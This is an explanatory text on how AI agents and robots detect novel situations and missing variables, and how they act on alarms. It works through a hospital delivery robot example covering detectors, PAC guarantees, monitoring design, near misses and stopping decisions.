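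Most benchmarks also test only one kind of novelty at a time. Tematelewo notes that a system trained to detect unusual objects may struggle when the lighting, viewing angle and visibility of objects change as well. A hospital robot would meet all of these changes, often on the same trip. Detection is good enough to supply useful warnings, but the published averages are a poor guide to how many novelties a particular robot would miss.

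### Why a novel input can look familiar

*Learning and the Unknown*, a survey of the field, warns that "uncertain is not unknown". Low confidence usually means that a classifier can't decide between the classes it knows, but it may still be confident about an input that belongs to none of them.

Training the insect classifier divided the space of all possible images into 54 regions, one for each group. Images near a boundary get low confidence, but a picture of a leaf can fall deep inside a region, and the classifier will then confidently call it an insect. Softmax makes this worse because its probabilities add up to 1 over the known classes, with nothing left for "none of these".

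People can also construct "fooling images", which look meaningless to a person but which a network classifies with high confidence. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) found that rejecting low-confidence images helped somewhat with unknown objects but did not solve the problem of fooling images. Ordinary objects can also cause confident errors. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for a network's tendency to confidently mistake novel categories for very similar familiar ones.

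Dietterich's explanation for why the highest logit can detect novel objects also accounts for many of its failures. A network learns to detect visual features that distinguish the familiar classes. Each logit is a weighted sum of these features, ℓₖ = Σⱼ wⱼₖzⱼ, where zⱼ is how strongly the image activates feature j and wⱼₖ is how much that feature counts towards class k. Novel objects tend to activate fewer features, so their logits are lower. In one network, images of familiar classes strongly activated about ten features on average, and images of novel classes about six.

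According to the familiarity hypothesis, a network detects novelty through the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. For example, a network trained without images of elephants flags an elephant as novel because the elephant's head doesn't activate the features of known animals, while the trunk and tusks contribute little.

A logit could also fall because the object activates features with negative weights for that class, which add negative terms to the sum. If a network had a feature for long, flexible shapes with a negative weight for "horse", the presence of an elephant's trunk would lower the horse logit.

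Dietterich and a colleague tested the two possibilities by blurring the main object in each photograph and measuring which features changed. A feature that weakened was responding to something on the object. For photographs of novel classes, they then calculated how much each type of feature contributed to the change in the highest logit. Nearly all the variation came from features that respond to an object's presence and count in favour of a class, while those that respond to its presence and count against a class contributed almost nothing.

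The hypothesis also predicts that hiding part of a familiar object will make it look novel. Blurring familiar objects reduced the detector's AUROC from 0.67 to 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Blurring is an extreme version of a blocked view, but the result fits the prediction. Dietterich reports similar results for how features contribute in vision transformers, a more recent type of network. The evidence is good for image classifiers that use the highest logit, but it doesn't show that every detector works this way.

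If the hypothesis is right, the model will still classify an elephant with wings as an elephant, because all the usual features are present and the wings don't affect the elephant logit. A photograph that contains both a familiar object and a novel one can pass as familiar for the same reason. The hospital robot's camera would have this problem with floor polish, which makes the floor shine but doesn't change the walls, doors or people. But a familiar porter half hidden by a trolley might set off an alarm.

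Distance should in principle do better, because unexpected wings would move the image away from every known elephant. But the wings affect the distance only if the network represents them. Training also moves the familiar classes away from the centre of the feature space and leaves many novel images near it, where they aren't outliers. Other novel images land inside the familiar clusters.

Training on more classes seems to help a network detect novel ones. In another experiment, a network had to separate ten familiar classes from ten novel ones. Adding 80 further classes to its training raised the AUROC of the highest logit from 0.76 to 0.89, even though the detector ignored the logits of the added classes. The novel images still activated fewer features than the familiar ones, so the network probably got better at detecting when features were absent.

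### A guarantee and what it costs

A hospital might want a guarantee that its detector will catch, for example, 95% of novel cases. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) showed how to provide one without labelled examples of novel cases. The method needs a set containing only familiar cases, an unlabelled set containing both familiar and novel cases, and an upper limit on α, the share of novel cases in the second set.

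Suppose engineers have a clean set of trips and an unchecked set in which they know 10% of trips are novel. At a certain threshold, 80% of the clean scores and 72.5% of the unchecked scores fall below it and count as ordinary. Familiar trips make up 90% of the unchecked set, so those scoring below the threshold should account for 0.9 × 80%, or 72%, of the set. The remaining 0.5% must be novel trips that scored below the threshold. Since novel trips are 10% of the set, the detector misses 5% of them.

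In general, if F₀, Fₘ and Fₐ are the shares of clean, unchecked and novel cases that score below a threshold, then:

Fₐ = (Fₘ − (1 − α)F₀) / α

The method uses the highest threshold that keeps this estimate of the missed share within the limit. It works with any anomaly score, but a poor score causes more false alarms. In the example, the robot catches 95% of novel trips while flagging 20% of familiar ones. With a score no better than random, it would have to flag 95% of familiar trips too.

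The engineers may know only an upper bound on α. If they use that bound, the guarantee still holds, provided novel cases tend to score higher than familiar ones, but the detector raises more false alarms. If they assumed 20% in the example, they would calculate that the detector was missing 42.5% of novel trips instead of 5%, and would lower the threshold unnecessarily.

Finding a safe upper limit on α is difficult. Dietterich notes that the data generally don't determine α, and that under reasonable assumptions his group could estimate a probable lower limit. The guarantee, however, requires an upper limit, so engineers have to rely on their knowledge of the hospital or examine a sample of trips by hand.

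The method also needs a great deal of data when novelty is rare. Liu and colleagues prove that it is enough for each set to contain more than

½ ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1/ε)² × ((2 − α)/α)²

cases, where ε is the permitted shortfall in the detection rate and δ is the permitted chance of a larger one. Suppose the engineers aim to catch 95% of novel trips and want to be 95% sure of catching at least 90%. If α is 10%, the formula requires about 315,000 trips in each set. If α is 1%, it requires about 35 million, and if α is 0.1%, about 3.5 billion. Smaller samples may sometimes be enough, but in Liu and colleagues' simulations the method often fell short of its target when the samples were small and novelties were rare.

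The guarantee also covers only novel cases like those already in the unchecked set. Their share may change later, as long as their distribution stays the same. The method could therefore help with polish that the cleaners have been applying all along without the engineers' knowledge, but the guarantee doesn't cover a new kind of obstacle that first appears next month. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues later wrote, in *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (2022), that no algorithm offers guarantees of this kind under general assumptions.

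### When detection cannot be learned

Theorists have also asked whether a detector could learn to recognise any novelty from familiar examples alone. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) identify a necessary condition for this and prove that it is impossible in several settings. They add that some of the assumptions behind these negative results may not hold in practice.

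The simplest obstacle is that different causes can produce the same observations. For example, no rule based on trip times alone can tell polish from crowds, because both can slow a trip by the same amount.

Garov and Chaudhuri prove that detection can be impossible even when familiar and novel cases never overlap. Suppose the robot has recorded wheel speeds of 50 and 52 on ordinary floors. A speed of 51 might be ordinary but not yet recorded, or it might occur only on polish. However many speeds the robot records, gaps remain between them, and it can't tell from its records which explanation is right for a speed in a gap.

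An agent can learn to detect novel cases if its designers can assume a minimum gap between those cases and familiar ones. If every wheel speed on polish differs by more than 3 units from every speed on ordinary floors, the robot can accept any speed within 3 units of one it has recorded on ordinary floors and flag the rest. It will never miss polish, and its false alarms will become rarer as it records more ordinary trips. Garov and Chaudhuri show that if the familiar cases also lie within a region of limited size, designers can calculate in advance how many examples will be enough. Without that limit, a detector can still learn, but no single number of examples is enough for every possible set of familiar cases.

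These results may explain why detectors do fairly well on benchmarks despite the pessimistic theory, since many benchmarks contain novelties that are clearly separated from the familiar classes. But the robot's designers can't tell from the records of ordinary trips whether polish is separated from those trips by any particular gap. They need some other reason to believe that it is, such as knowing how wheels behave on slippery surfaces.

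### How many alarms are real

Even a good detector will produce mostly false alarms if novelty is rare enough. Suppose one trip in 1,000 involves something novel, and the detector catches 75% of novel trips with a false alarm rate of 1%. In 100,000 trips, 100 will be novel, and the detector will flag 75 of them. It will also flag 1% of the 99,900 ordinary trips, or 999. Only 75 of the 1,074 alarms, about 7%, will be real.

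The term "false alarm rate" can make this easy to miss. Tematelewo uses it to mean the share of alarms that are false, which is 93% in this example, although the detector flags only 1% of ordinary trips. The AUROC doesn't show the problem either, because it compares novel and familiar cases in pairs, regardless of how common each kind is.

Catching all 100 novelties would raise the share of alarms that are real to only about 9%. Reducing false alarms would help much more. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag only about 0.075% of ordinary trips while still catching 75% of novel ones. At the error rates from the letters test, where catching 95% of novelties meant rejecting half of the familiar cases, only about one alarm in 500 would be real.

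A second observation can help if the novelty lasts. Suppose the robot travels the same corridor again and raises another alarm. An alarm is 75 times as likely on a novel trip as on an ordinary one, so two alarms multiply the original odds of 1 to 999 by 75 × 75. The probability of a real novelty rises from 7% to about 85%. This assumes that false alarms on the two trips are independent. If a badly parked trolley caused the first alarm and is still there on the second trip, the second alarm adds very little evidence.

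## Widening the set of variables an agent monitors

A detector can score only what the agent measures, and designers tend to measure what the task needs. A hospital needs its samples delivered on time, so designers may monitor only a delivery robot's trip times. A thin film of floor polish may not change those times, because the robot's speed controller turns the wheels faster to maintain the intended speed. But if the robot brakes for someone stepping out of a doorway, it can slide into them.

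The wheels would have given an earlier warning. If their circumference is half a metre, they should turn 60 times in a 30-metre corridor, but on polish they might slip and turn 66 times. If the ratio of wheel distance to true distance on dry floors averages 1, with a standard deviation of 0.02, that trip's ratio of 1.1 is five standard deviations above the mean. The robot can detect this without a variable for the floor, provided it has a second measure of distance, such as laser scans matched to a map, and expects the two to agree.

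The ratio is a monitored variable, a quantity that the agent measures and compares with an expectation, whether or not its decisions use it. Dietterich's research plan, which Kumar (2016) reproduces in *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*, calls for AI systems to consider as many variables as possible so that they can detect anomalies and unknown side effects of their actions. A robot that knocks over warning signs can still deliver on time, for example, so monitoring only its delivery times would miss this side effect. But every extra monitor can raise false alarms, so designers have to choose which variables to watch rather than monitor as many as possible. They also need a source of expectations about those variables.

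### Predictions made alongside the task

One source of additional variables to monitor is the network that does the task. In the early 1990s, Pomerleau's *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* described a network that steered a test vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. The network took in a camera image of 30 by 32 points, compressed it into a much smaller set of internal features, and used those features to choose among 30 steering directions. Pomerleau added a second set of outputs, one for each of the 960 points, to reproduce the image from the same features. The network learned both tasks from several hundred images collected in about three minutes while a person drove.

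On a new road, the system calculated the reconstruction error as 1 minus the correlation between the real image and the reconstruction. Pomerleau preferred correlation to a point-by-point difference because changes in overall brightness or contrast, which also happen on familiar roads, don't affect correlation.

He tested the idea on a quarter-mile stretch that began as a single lane, passed a fork and became a two-lane street. The network had learned to drive on one lane. Its reconstruction error correlated with its steering error (the difference between its steering and a person's) at 0.92, and both rose at the fork and on the two-lane street. The correlation is strikingly high, but it comes from a single short drive, so the exact figure means little for other roads.

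The vehicle used the score to slow down when reconstruction was poor. It also ran several networks at once, each trained on a different kind of road, and let the one with the lowest reconstruction error steer. It drove this way on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 mph. If every network had a high error, none of them suited the road, which a ranking of the networks alone could not have shown.

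Pomerleau attributed the success to the network's small size and narrow training, which left it unable to encode an arbitrary scene. Larger networks may lack this limitation. Dietterich warns that designers must carefully restrict a deep network of this type, or it will learn to compress images in general and reproduce novel ones as well as familiar ones. He adds that very few people can get the method to work. Reconstruction can also fail for reasons unrelated to the task. For example, new posters on a corridor wall would raise the error, although they don't affect the robot's steering. Pomerleau also worried that reconstruction would use up features the network needed for steering, but he saw no sign of this in his tests.

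The hospital robot would probably do better to predict a few quantities physically connected to driving, such as wheel turns and motor current. It would use its commands and load to predict the readings, then compare them with the real ones. This design fails when something goes wrong but these predictions stay accurate. For example, the wheels may grip perfectly on wet paint while the robot tracks paint through a ward.

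### Expectations drawn from a plan

A plan is another source of expectations, because it works only if certain things are true. Veloso, Pollack and Cox (1998), in *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments*, built a planner that recorded its reasons for each choice and monitored both the facts its current plan relied on and those that had led it to reject other plans. If the hospital robot chose corridor A because the corridor was clear and the lift was out of order, it would monitor both the corridor and the lift. If the lift were repaired, the plan would still work, but a better one might be possible.

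The planner could also monitor a group of objects. If its task is to collect every sample from a ward's desk, it would add a step to the plan when a new sample appears and remove one when someone else takes a sample away.

In one experiment, Veloso and colleagues created artificial problems whose solutions had up to 30 steps. Partway through planning, they changed the world so that a shorter solution became available. The planner with monitors switched to it and finished sooner, though it saved less time when the change came late. In another experiment, they removed a condition that the planner had no means of restoring. The planner found a valid plan with monitors but produced a faulty one without them. These experiments showed that the method could work on problems designed around the facts that the planner was monitoring, when sensing used almost no resources. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring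 of Plan Preconditions* criticizes schemes that replan as soon as a condition fails, because they ignore the resources that monitoring uses and because the failure may be temporary. For example, a traffic jam on a road that the agent won't reach for hours may not justify a new plan.

A planner with no variable for the floor will never choose a corridor because of its floor, so it will never monitor the floor for that reason. It can still detect some of the floor's effects. If the plan predicts that the robot will reach the pharmacy door after a minute of driving, and the robot is ten metres short, the planner can detect the difference even though nothing in its model explains it.

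In goal-driven autonomy, an agent compares what it observes after each action with what its plan predicted (Aha, 2018, *Goal Reasoning*). If the two don't match, it looks for an explanation, may form a new goal in response, and then decides which of its goals to pursue. *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, 2010) introduced one such agent, ARTUE. In one scenario, a storm arrives while ARTUE's ship is carrying cargo. In another, a hidden submarine attacks while the ship is identifying nearby vessels, and ARTUE adds the goal of finding and destroying the submarine. *Goal-Driven Autonomy for Responding to Unexpected Events in Strategy Simulations* (Klenk, Molineaux and Aha, 2012) reports that in scenarios with unobserved objects or facts, or opportunities outside the original mission, ARTUE did better than an agent that planned once and an agent that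 replanned for the same goal after each mismatch.

McKenney and Ruml (2023), in *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA*, argue that a good planner can do the same without a separate system for managing goals. They note that ARTUE relied on hand-written rules to turn explanations into goals. ARTUE's designers found that it did worse without its goal-reasoning component, but McKenney and Ruml reply that a result from one design doesn't show that every good design needs that component.

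McKenney and Ruml's own agent is a navy ship that protects four cargo ships from one to three hidden submarines on a grid of 49 squares. Before each move, the agent generates 30 arrangements of submarines that fit its observations. It plans five steps ahead in each and picks the move with the lowest average cost. Over 200 random worlds, it did better than every rival strategy except one that could see the submarines, and it began to patrol without being instructed to. Two of the rival strategies resembled the agents that ARTUE had beaten, but they didn't run ARTUE itself, so the comparison with ARTUE is indirect.

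The ship's model included submarines from the start, along with their maximum possible number. The hidden submarines were therefore known unknowns, which a planner that samples possible worlds can handle. The planner could not have accounted for an iceberg unless its designers had included icebergs in the worlds it sampled. ARTUE depended similarly on its hand-written rules.

*Expectations for agents with goal-driven autonomy* (Dannenhauer, Muñoz-Avila and Cox, 2020) examines how much of its environment an agent should check, using two simulated worlds. In Marsworld, the agent makes a signal by switching on beacons or lighting fires and flares, any of which may go out after it has moved on. In Blockscraft, it builds a tower of ten blocks while other builders remove some of them. Looking at nearby things has no cost, but checking anything out of view does.

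In the first experiment, with 1,000 random scenarios in each world, agents that checked only what concerned their next action usually stopped too soon, believing they had succeeded. Agents that kept checking everything their past actions had achieved reached all their goals, with far lower sensing costs than agents that checked everything they had ever seen. The second experiment made the worlds less stable and let every agent verify its goal before stopping, so all of them eventually succeeded. The table gives their average sensing costs as a percentage of the maximum possible.

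| What the agent checks | Marsworld | Blockscraft |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions for the next action | 15.1 | 13.3 |
| Conditions and effects of the next action | 15.7 | 16.0 |
| All its past achievements, after every action | 9.6 | 20.4 |
| The same, every 2 actions | 5.1 | 11.5 |
| The same, every 5 actions | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| The same, every 10 actions | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| The same, every 20 actions | 7.3 | 8.1 |

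Checking every five actions required the least sensing overall in both worlds. An agent that checked less often did less routine sensing, but it more often wrongly believed it had finished and then needed extra checks. The best interval presumably depends on how fast the world changes, which Dannenhauer and colleagues left for later work. Their results also concern failures that the agent could already describe, such as a beacon going out. They show how little sensing an agent needs to keep track of the things in its model, but not how often a cause missing from the model would disturb one of those things in time to alert the agent.

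### Searching the model's errors for a missing variable

Engineers can also log signals that the model ignores and test whether any of them predicts the model's mistakes. This can work even when the model's average error is zero. The robot that attributed every slow trip through corridor A to crowds still predicted correctly that 47.5% of trips would be slow, so a monitor that tracked only the average error would not detect the problem.

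Suppose the robot's camera happens to record how much light the floor reflects, and engineers sort 200 past trips by that signal. All 50 trips on shiny floors were slow, but only 45 of the 150 on dull floors were. The model had predicted that 47.5% of the trips in each group would be slow. Sorting by the camera's signal reveals errors that had cancelled out across the full set of trips.

Real signals are rarely this accurate. If the camera classes 70% of polished floors as shiny but also 30% of dry ones, the shiny group will contain about 80 trips, and about 61% of those will be slow, compared with 39% of the other 120. The gap is about three standard errors. That would be good evidence if the engineers had tested only reflection, but if they had tested 100 signals, all useless, there would still be about an 11% chance of finding a gap that large in at least one. To reduce that chance to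 1% and still have a 50% chance of detecting the camera's signal, they would need about 300 trips. It is usually simpler to pick the most promising signal from the old trips and test it on new ones.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2020) examined a classifier for detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Many of the patients already had a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, but the data had no label for it. After a specialist labelled the drains, the team found that the classifier's AUROC for telling affected images from unaffected ones was 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.77 for those without, the untreated patients who most needed the diagnosis.

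Someone had to think of chest drains before checking them, so researchers have tried to automate the search. In *Domino*, Sabri Eyuboglu and colleagues (2022) grouped cases that looked alike and on which a model made similar errors, then generated a verbal description of each group. In 1,235 test settings where they knew which group a model handled badly, the method found that group 36% of the time, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Finding nothing with such a search is therefore weak evidence that nothing is missing.

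The search also needs recorded errors. While the polish is thin and every delivery is on time, there are no errors in trip times that the floor's reflection could predict. Even when a variable predicts errors well, that doesn't show that it causes them. If the cleaners polish at midnight, the hour will predict slow trips about as well as the shine does, but a robot that learned to avoid midnight would make mistakes as soon as the cleaners changed their schedule.

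### Asking people to find confident mistakes

An agent can't reliably point out its own worst errors, because it may be most confident when it is wrong. Kumar reports that when Dietterich's team tested one type of classifier on objects from unfamiliar classes, more training data increased its confidence that the objects belonged to classes in its training data. Inspecting random cases is slow. If one confident answer in 500 is wrong, reviewers will check an average of 500 answers for each mistake they find.

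In *Beat the Machine* (2015), Josh Attenberg, Panos Ipeirotis and Foster Provost made a game of finding a classifier's mistakes. They asked people for examples that it would get wrong, such as web pages with hate speech that it would pass as harmless, and paid more for a mistake the more confident the classifier had been. The players found more errors than conventional sampling did, and many more that the classifier had made with high confidence. The mistakes also tended to form coherent groups that the model had missed completely. Players can use everything they know about the world, including things that no sensor or training set captures. But their submissions aren't a random sample, so a company can't use them to estimate how often its classifier fails.

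Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, instead used an algorithm to decide which cases people should check. It groups the cases a classifier is confident about by similar features. It then asks people to label a limited number of them, choosing more from groups where labels have revealed mistakes but still occasionally trying the others. In their main illustration, a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white or brown cats confidently labels a white dog as a cat. After people found a few such errors, the algorithm would send them more pictures of pale animals to check.

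The method works only if errors cluster and the recorded features can distinguish the clusters. Gagan Bansal and Daniel Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, also object that it values each mistake separately, so an algorithm can score highly by finding 50 misclassified images of white dogs without searching for other kinds of error. Their model rewards a set of mistakes for how well it represents the cases the classifier is likely to be given, and their method did better on four datasets.

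Both papers use "unknown unknown" to mean a confident mistake, which is only a symptom of the kind of omission that matters to a decision-making agent. The classifier that mislabeled the white dog already had "dog" as a possible label, so its mistake did not come from a missing label.

Ramya Ramakrishnan and colleagues come closer to the robot's problem in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Their agents learned to act in a simulator and then moved to a world with a feature they couldn't represent. A person who could see the feature either demonstrated the right action or corrected the agent's. Because the agent treated several real situations as the same state, it received conflicting advice about how to act in it. For example, an observer might let the hospital robot drive at full speed down a clear corridor on most nights and stop it on others. Ramakrishnan and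 colleagues combined the conflicting labels to estimate how likely each state was to include a situation where the agent would act wrongly, and trained a second model to predict this for unlabelled states.

In tests on two simple video games, this method predicted blind spots better than the baseline methods. The agent could then ask for help only where it was likely to need it. The type of advice affected the results. A correction shows that an action was unacceptable, whereas a demonstration that differs from the agent's choice may only show that both options were good. Conflicting instructions are a useful clue for the robot, because an observer who gives them in what the robot takes to be the same situation is probably responding to something the robot's model omits.

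Outside observers help only if designers use what those observers know. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's designers did not use what people knew about jaywalkers. People may also fail to notice a problem, or assume that the machine has allowed for it.

### Near misses

Accidents are usually too rare to reveal a problem quickly. If the robot hits someone once in 10,000 trips and has a near miss once in 100, then in 1,000 trips it will have about ten near misses and a 90% chance of no collision. Dietterich notes that organisations with very good safety records treat near misses as symptoms of a fault in the system. Near misses are especially useful for detecting a gradual loss of safety, for example after budget or staff cuts, before any accident happens.

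Some near misses are easy to record. If designers set a margin of half a metre around the top of a staircase, the robot can log each time it enters the margin. This works only for hazards the designers have already listed.

Dietterich describes a kind of near miss that is harder to detect. In his example, a car must stay at least two metres from pedestrians. A pedestrian sees it coming and jumps out of the way, so the car passes at the required distance and its software registers no problem. He calls this a counterfactual near miss because there would have been an accident if the pedestrian had not moved.

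To find such cases, a car could save its predictions and compare them with events. Suppose it is travelling at 10 metres per second towards someone standing 15 metres ahead. If the car keeps going and the person stays still, it will reach them in 1.5 seconds, so the predicted gap is zero. If the recorded gap was 2.5 metres and the car neither braked nor steered, the person must have moved. A program could search the logs for every case where the prediction broke the two-metre rule, the car did nothing and the rule held anyway.

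That method depends on the car's predictions, so an omission in the model can also hide the evidence of that omission. For most of the last seconds in Tempe, the software predicted that the woman would stay still or travel along the neighbouring lane. If she had jumped out of the way, a search of those predictions might well have found no near miss.

A simpler approach is to record sudden movements by other people, regardless of what the model predicted. Traffic engineers have done something similar since the late 1960s, when Stuart Perkins and Joseph Harris of General Motors counted brake lights and swerves at junctions as signs of conflict between vehicles. The hospital robot could count how often someone within two metres stops abruptly or steps aside. Many people will step aside to be polite, so a single sidestep proves little. But if sidesteps rise from 3 to 9 per 100 trips after a software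 update, or are three times as common in one corridor as in similar ones, somebody should investigate.

### What a hundred monitors cost

Each of these methods adds monitors, and more monitors produce more false alarms. Suppose the robot has 100 monitors that vary independently on ordinary trips, and each flags 1% of those trips. The chance that no monitor flags a given trip is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so about 63% of ordinary trips trigger at least one false alarm. Rare novelties would be even harder to pick out among these alarms than with the single detector considered earlier.

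The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of monitors. With 100 monitors, limiting false alarms to 1% of all trips means each monitor may flag only 0.01% of them. If readings follow a normal distribution and a monitor flags only high ones, this raises its threshold from 2.33 standard deviations above the mean to 3.72. Adding 99 monitors that a fault doesn't affect therefore makes it less likely that the one it does affect will flag it. If the fault raises that monitor's readings by three standard deviations, the chance falls from about 75% to about 24%.

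Real monitors are seldom independent. Wheel speed and motor current tend to rise together, so their false alarms often happen on the same trips, and fewer than 63% of trips have one. The correction still keeps false alarms within the limit, but it is stricter than necessary.

If the fault lasts, the robot can recover most of the lost detection ability by averaging over several trips. The average of four trips has half the standard deviation of a single trip, so the same shift equals six standard deviations of the average, and the monitor detects it about 99% of the time even at the stricter threshold. If a fault appears and causes harm on the same trip, the monitor has only a 24% chance of detecting it on that trip.

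Grouping related monitors can also help. If polish shifts wheel turns, motor current, vibration and steering corrections by only 1.5 standard deviations each, testing the four separately at the corrected threshold would raise at least one alarm on about 5% of polished trips. If engineers add up these four readings and group the other monitors in fours too, they have 25 groups to test instead of 100 monitors, and the combined score detects the polish about 36% of the time. But grouping makes a fault that affects only one monitor harder to detect. If only motor current shifts, by three standard deviations, detection falls from 24% to about 3%. Grouping therefore suits faults whose pattern engineers can guess, and an unknown unknown may not follow that pattern.

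Rotating the monitors reduces sensing, which used the most resources in Dannenhauer and colleagues' simulations, but it slows detection. If the robot checks ten monitors per trip and works through all 100 in ten trips, each can flag 0.1% of the readings it checks within the same overall limit. A lasting shift of three standard deviations then takes about 17 trips to detect, on average, compared with about four if the robot checks every monitor on every trip. Rotation makes sense for slow changes such as tyre wear, when readings use a lot of resources. The robot will usually miss a fault that lasts for one trip, because it checks each monitor on only one trip in ten.

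Engineers can also rank the monitors and give the most important ones a larger share of the permitted false alarms. If ten of 100 monitors share 90% of the allowance, each of the ten detects a three-standard-deviation shift about 45% of the time, and each of the other 90 about 11% of the time. Ranking by the severity of the possible harm seems easier to defend than ranking by the estimated likelihood of a fault, because engineers will have underestimated the faults they haven't thought of. Engineers might also let the minor monitors feed a weekly report, where a false alarm takes a few minutes of someone's time, and allow only a few monitors to stop the robot in a corridor.

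### Signals that nobody records

All of these calculations assume that the fault shifts at least one reading. Dietterich cites the safety researcher David Woods, who observed that surprises often don't show up through an organisation's standard sensors and lines of communication. Designers choose sensors for the problems they have in mind, and some of the repairs Dietterich suggests, such as adding a sensor or a state variable, become possible only after someone has discovered the gap by other means.

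A robot's sensor may also record too coarsely. A wheel that slips for half a second will barely change a reading averaged over a minute. Storing every reading at full detail would take more space, but the robot could hold the last 30 seconds of detailed readings temporarily and save them whenever it brakes hard or someone nearby jumps aside.

Some harms can't be detected from any combination of the variables the robot monitors. Suppose its wheels carry bacteria from one ward to another, while its deliveries arrive on time, its wheels turn as often as they should, and nobody has to step out of its way. The hospital's infection team might discover the problem weeks later by comparing patients' test results with the robot's route logs, but only if someone had kept those logs, which had served no purpose until then.

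## Acting on an alarm before its cause is known

When a monitor flags the hospital robot's wheels, the robot can tell that its readings don't fit its model, but not why. An engineer might need a day to find the cause, but the robot has to act within a second or so, using only the suspect model.

### When to stop

The simplest choice is between stopping for a check and carrying on. Let p be the probability that the model is wrong, L the loss from carrying on if it is, and C the loss from stopping, whether or not the model is wrong. Carrying on causes no extra loss if the alarm is false, so its expected loss is pL. The robot should therefore stop when pL > C.

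Suppose a robot uses the detector whose alarms were real about 7% of the time, and each stop takes 5 minutes. Stopping at all of 100 alarms takes 500 minutes. If carrying on through a real problem loses 60 minutes, ignoring all 100 alarms loses 7 × 60, or 420 minutes, so the robot should carry on. If each real problem loses 100 minutes instead, the total is 700 minutes and the robot should stop. The two choices lose the same amount of time when each real problem loses 5 / 0.07, or about 71 minutes.

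A little more evidence can change that point considerably. Once a second, independent alarm raises the probability to 85%, the robot should stop for any loss above about 6 minutes.

The rule's weakness is that p and L usually come from the suspect model. The 7% rests on the assumption that one trip in 1,000 involves something novel. If the true figure is one in 200, about 27% of alarms are real and the break-even loss falls to 18 minutes. A robot still using 7% that expects to lose 60 minutes by ignoring a real alarm would then carry on when it should stop. An error in L can be worse. The longest delay in the robot's model is a ten-minute trip. If it took that as its greatest possible loss, it would carry on unless it was more than 50% sure that its model was wrong, even with irreplaceable blood samples on board.

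Designers can set L themselves instead. They know the robot's weight, top speed and cargo, which limit the damage from most accidents, including ones they haven't thought of. They could give a robot a low L when it carries clean linen and a high one when it carries blood. This doesn't cover everything, since the harm from bacteria on the wheels depends little on weight or speed.

### When stopping is the dangerous choice

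The rule also works only if stopping prevents the loss. A car that stops in a motorway lane may cause the crash it was meant to avoid, and a robot that stops outside an operating theatre may block an emergency team.

Let S be the cost of stopping when the model is wrong, and keep C for the cost when the alarm is false. The expected loss from stopping is then (1 − p)C + pS, and the robot should stop when

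p(L − S) > (1 − p)C

If S equals C, this reduces to the simpler rule. Suppose that carrying on through a real problem loses 100 minutes and stopping loses 80. The left side is 0.07 × 20, or 1.4, and the right side is 0.93 × 5, or 4.65, so the robot should carry on, although it would have stopped under the simpler rule. If stopping during a real problem is at least as harmful as carrying on, the robot shouldn't stop, however sure it is that something is wrong.

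The one-second delay before braking in Tempe was a crude way to handle this problem. It was meant to prevent needless emergency braking, which is dangerous, but it also applied when the emergency was real.

### Fallbacks, reversible actions and gentler plans

Designers can prepare a fallback state, a condition the agent can enter without knowing what is wrong. The robot might stand against a wall with its lights on, and a car might park off the road. A fallback works only if the unknown cause doesn't affect the fallback state or the way into it. If the robot locks its wheels on a polished ramp, for example, it may slide to the bottom.

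Handing control to a person is also a fallback. Dietterich's *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of Colgan Air flight 3407, which crashed near Buffalo in 2009. In his account, the autopilot compensated for ice on the aircraft without the pilots' knowledge until it had to hand back control. The official inquiry found that the ice had little effect and blamed the captain's wrong response to a stall warning. In both accounts, the crew took over an aircraft whose condition they had misjudged.

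Another approach is to prefer actions that the agent can undo. The robot could wait outside a lift instead of entering it, or keep a sample on board instead of dropping it through a hatch. It then loses only a few minutes if the alarm is false, and still has its other options if the alarm is real. This assumes that the model is right about what the robot can undo. Reversing down a corridor returns the robot to its earlier position, but it doesn't make the sample fresh again or remove wet paint that the wheels have spread along the floor.

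The robot can also keep its plan and carry it out more gently. Dietterich points out that an optimal plan often lies at the edge of what its constraints allow, which is where the model is most likely to be wrong. Suppose the robot must be able to stop within half a metre. The fastest plan uses the speed at which the model predicts it will need exactly that distance. If polish cuts the wheels' grip to a quarter, the robot needs 2 metres. At half the speed it needs only half a metre even on polish, because braking distance rises with the square of speed. Slowing down helps if the unknown cause does more harm at higher speed. It doesn't help with wet paint, and it makes things worse if the problem is a sample getting warm.

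Sometimes the agent can work out which part of its model has failed without knowing why. Dietterich suggests marking that part as unreliable and looking for a plan that doesn't depend on it. He describes a method for finding broken sensors in a network of more than 500 African weather stations. If a station reports a temperature and a humidity that rarely occur together, either sensor could be at fault. To tell which, the method also scores each sensor against its own recent readings and against neighbouring stations, then calculates which combination of working and broken sensors best explains all the scores. If the temperature readings look normal over time, the humidity sensor is probably broken.

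The hospital robot could do the same when its wheels measure a corridor as 33 metres and its laser as 30. If the laser readings match the positions of the doors on its map, the wheel readings are suspect, and the robot can navigate by laser without finding out that floor polish is making its wheels slip. It should also slow down, because it still needs its wheels to brake.

### A second method that fails differently

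Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, observed that people usually know several ways to do a thing, so if one fails they can try another. An agent can do the same with a portfolio, a set of different methods for one task. If two methods each fail on 10% of problems, both fail on 1% when the failures are independent, but on 10% when they fail on the same problems. A portfolio therefore helps only if the unknown cause of a failure does not affect every method.

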